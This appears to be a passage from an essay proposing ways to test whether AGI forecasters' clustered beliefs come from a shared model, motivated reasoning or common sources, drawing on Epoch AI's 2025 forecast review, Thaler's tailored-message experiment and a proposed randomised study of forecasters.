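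Nearly everyone has recently been wrong in the same direction, which further complicates these tests. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with earlier forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and AI company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd was more optimistic than most about AI's performance on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but still predicted a score of 32 percent by the end of 2026. AI scored 94 percent that September.

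Someone with long timelines who underestimated every benchmark may be no more biased than other people, who may have underestimated them too. Researchers should compare each person's errors with the average error on the same question. If forecasters in general were 20 points too low and this person was 25 points too low, only the extra five points might reflect their camp's bias.

Even then, mistakes that all favour one side don't prove motivated coherence, because a forecaster with a mistaken model will also make many mistakes in the same direction. To distinguish the two, the test has to include questions that the model doesn't bear on. A mistaken belief about how quickly algorithms improve could explain why all of someone's benchmark forecasts were too high, but not why the same person was also wrong, in their camp's favour, about whether China would sign an agreement.

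Epoch AI's review of forecasts for 2025 already allows a partial test. It covers 421 people. Half expected AI that could do every task by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10 percent chance that such AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes. If they had bent their forecasts to support this outlook, we would expect them to have overestimated AI's progress, its dangers and public alarm.

The forecasters' median was too high for public concern. They expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6 percent did. But they expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which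 it did. Their benchmark forecasts were too low on some tests and too high on another. These errors in both directions count against a strong shared bias, though a median could hide biased individuals.

Epoch AI also compared people who expected such AI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The first group tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, but the two groups' accuracy wasn't significantly different. Similar accuracy doesn't rule out bias, because one group's forecasts could have been too high by as much as the other's were too low. The 2030 cutoff also separates the camps imperfectly, since someone with a median of 2031, as Lifland had in April 2025, has short timelines but would fall into the later group.

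### Giving each person their own evidence

Motives are hard to distinguish from prior beliefs because unbiased people also trust a study more when it finds what they expected, as the earlier example of Ravi and Elsa showed. *The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2020) avoids this problem by giving people evidence tailored to their own beliefs.

Each person first answers a factual question with their median estimate, the value they think the true answer is equally likely to be above or below. They then get a message saying the answer is higher or lower than their median, and judge how likely it is that the source is truthful.

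An unbiased person should learn nothing about the source from the message. Suppose the source either always tells the truth or always lies, and it says whether the answer is higher or lower than the person's median. The person thinks each is 50 percent likely, so a truthful source and a lying source are equally likely to say "higher". Someone who was 50 percent confident in the source should therefore stay there, whatever their median was. If people consistently trust welcome messages more than unwelcome ones, their prior beliefs about the answer can't be the reason.

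Thaler found evidence of politically motivated reasoning on immigration, income mobility, crime, racial discrimination, gender, climate change and gun laws. So people seem to distort evidence to suit their politics, even in a study designed to rule out the usual explanation that doesn't involve bias.

Nobody can yet check a message about when AGI will arrive, but researchers could ask a question whose answer they know and participants don't, such as how much a new AI system speeds up programming in an unpublished trial. Ravi might give a median of 60 percent and Elsa 15 percent. The researchers would then tell each of them that the true figure was higher or lower than their median. If people with short timelines trusted "higher" more than "lower", and people with long timelines did the opposite, this would be good evidence that they were defending their camps' views.

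The design could also separate wishful thinking from the desire to protect a view or a reputation, two motives that are usually lumped together. Many people who expect AGI soon are afraid of it. News of slower progress would be a relief to them, but it would also suggest that their camp is wrong. If they trust such news too readily, that is wishful thinking, and if they distrust it, they are probably protecting their view or reputation.

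The main weakness is that people may not state their true median. Suppose someone says 20 percent but, on reflection, thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the answer is higher. The message "higher" should then raise their confidence in the source from 50 to 60 percent, even without motivated reasoning. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking people to confirm that they would be equally willing to bet on either side of their median.

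### A study of AGI forecasters

A single study could combine several of these tests. It could build on a pilot survey in which METR asked 18 experts and superforecasters what they would expect to happen if evaluations of AI's research abilities produced certain results. The next step would be to show people a real result and see whether they changed their minds as they had said they would.

Participants would first write down their cruxes on timelines, takeoff, control, China and AI rights. They would do this in separate sessions at least a week apart, because answering related questions together can make people's answers more consistent. They would also list the authors and colleagues they relied on for each topic.

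They would then give conditional probabilities. Suppose Jonas gives AGI by 2035 a 60 percent chance, and gives a fast takeoff a 70 percent chance if AGI arrives by then and a 20 percent chance if it doesn't. These estimates imply a 50 percent chance of a fast takeoff (0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 20). If he gave 75 percent when asked directly in an earlier session, his answers are inconsistent. One such mismatch could be carelessness, but if most members of his camp gave answers that were off in the same direction, they may have learned or adopted their view of takeoff separately from their reasons for it.

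Jonas would also say in advance how he would respond to particular findings. He might say his confidence in a fast takeoff would rise to 65 percent if a trial found that AI doubles the speed of AI research on a fixed set of chips, and fall to 35 percent if it found hardly any speed-up.

Next, the researchers would randomly divide participants into three groups. The first would see the real, unpublished result of such a trial. The second would see equally new evidence about the date of AGI that has little bearing on the speed of takeoff, such as plans for a very large government programme. The third would see something unrelated. Everyone could see all the material at the end.

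The first group's result would be welcome to one camp and unwelcome to the other. If both camps changed their views about as much as they had predicted, they would be treating the evidence consistently with their own models. If people changed their views as much as predicted after welcome news but much less after unwelcome news, motivated reasoning would be a better explanation. Stating a prediction might itself pressure people to stick to it, so the researchers should ask only half the participants for predictions and check whether the others respond differently.

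Follow-ups after one month and six months would show how long the changes lasted and whether any were delayed. If related beliefs changed only after a camp's best-known writers had commented on the result, and mostly among people who had read those writers, this would support the shared-source explanation.

The table summarises what each explanation predicts, assuming that it is the only one at work.

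| Test | Common cause | Motivated coherence | Shared source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views on China and AI rights | Only weakly related to timelines | Related if they matter to the camp's identity | Related if the same authors wrote about them |
| One forecast, two wordings | Similar dates, or a reason for the difference | Dates shift when a policy is at stake | The author's date for familiar wording, a guess otherwise |
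| Mistakes on settled questions | One-sided only where the model applies | One-sided on other questions too | The same mistakes as the author |
| Messages about one's own median | Equal trust in "higher" and "lower" | More trust in the welcome message | Equal trust if the source is anonymous |
| New evidence about the model | Related beliefs move as people predicted | They move less if the news is unwelcome | They hardly move at first |
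| Follow-up | Changes last unless new evidence arrives | Unwelcome changes fade | Related beliefs move after trusted authors comment |

No single row would settle which explanation is right, and a given person will probably fit different columns on different topics. For example, someone could base their view of takeoff on a model but take their view of China from an author they read. Researchers should therefore analyse each link between beliefs separately instead of classifying whole camps.

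If new evidence moved a related belief by 0.2 standard deviations, the study would need about 400 specialists in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. Adjusting for each person's earlier answers would reduce that to about 144 per group, or around 430 in total, if earlier and later answers had a correlation of 0.8. That is more than the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered the Forecasting Research Institute's question twice, though not vastly more. A smaller study could miss the modest spillovers that earlier experiments on political beliefs suggest are possible.

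### Checking one's own package

People can't run a randomised experiment on themselves, but they can borrow parts of these tests. Clearer Thinking suggests looking for two warning signs: agreeing with nearly every argument on your own side, and seeing no drawbacks in a policy you support. In debates about AGI, the first sign is most worrying when someone agrees with their camp on timelines, China, regulation and AI rights, but can't give a separate reason for each view.

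The second test is easy to apply. A supporter of a pause should be able to describe someone it would make worse off, and an opponent should be able to describe a plausible way for continued AI development to end badly.

A person could write down a date for AGI, put the note away for a month, and then answer a differently worded version of the question without looking at it. For each belief in the package, they could also record where they first came across it and what evidence would make them drop it. If every belief came from the same author, they could read someone who agrees with that author about timelines but disagrees about what follows from them.

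Before a major new result, such as METR's next measurement, forecasters could write down how a high or a low figure would change each of their beliefs. If they later explain away a figure they had said would matter, they can check their reasoning against what they wrote. After a year or two, they could sort their mistakes by which camp each one favoured and compare them with other forecasters' mistakes on the same questions.
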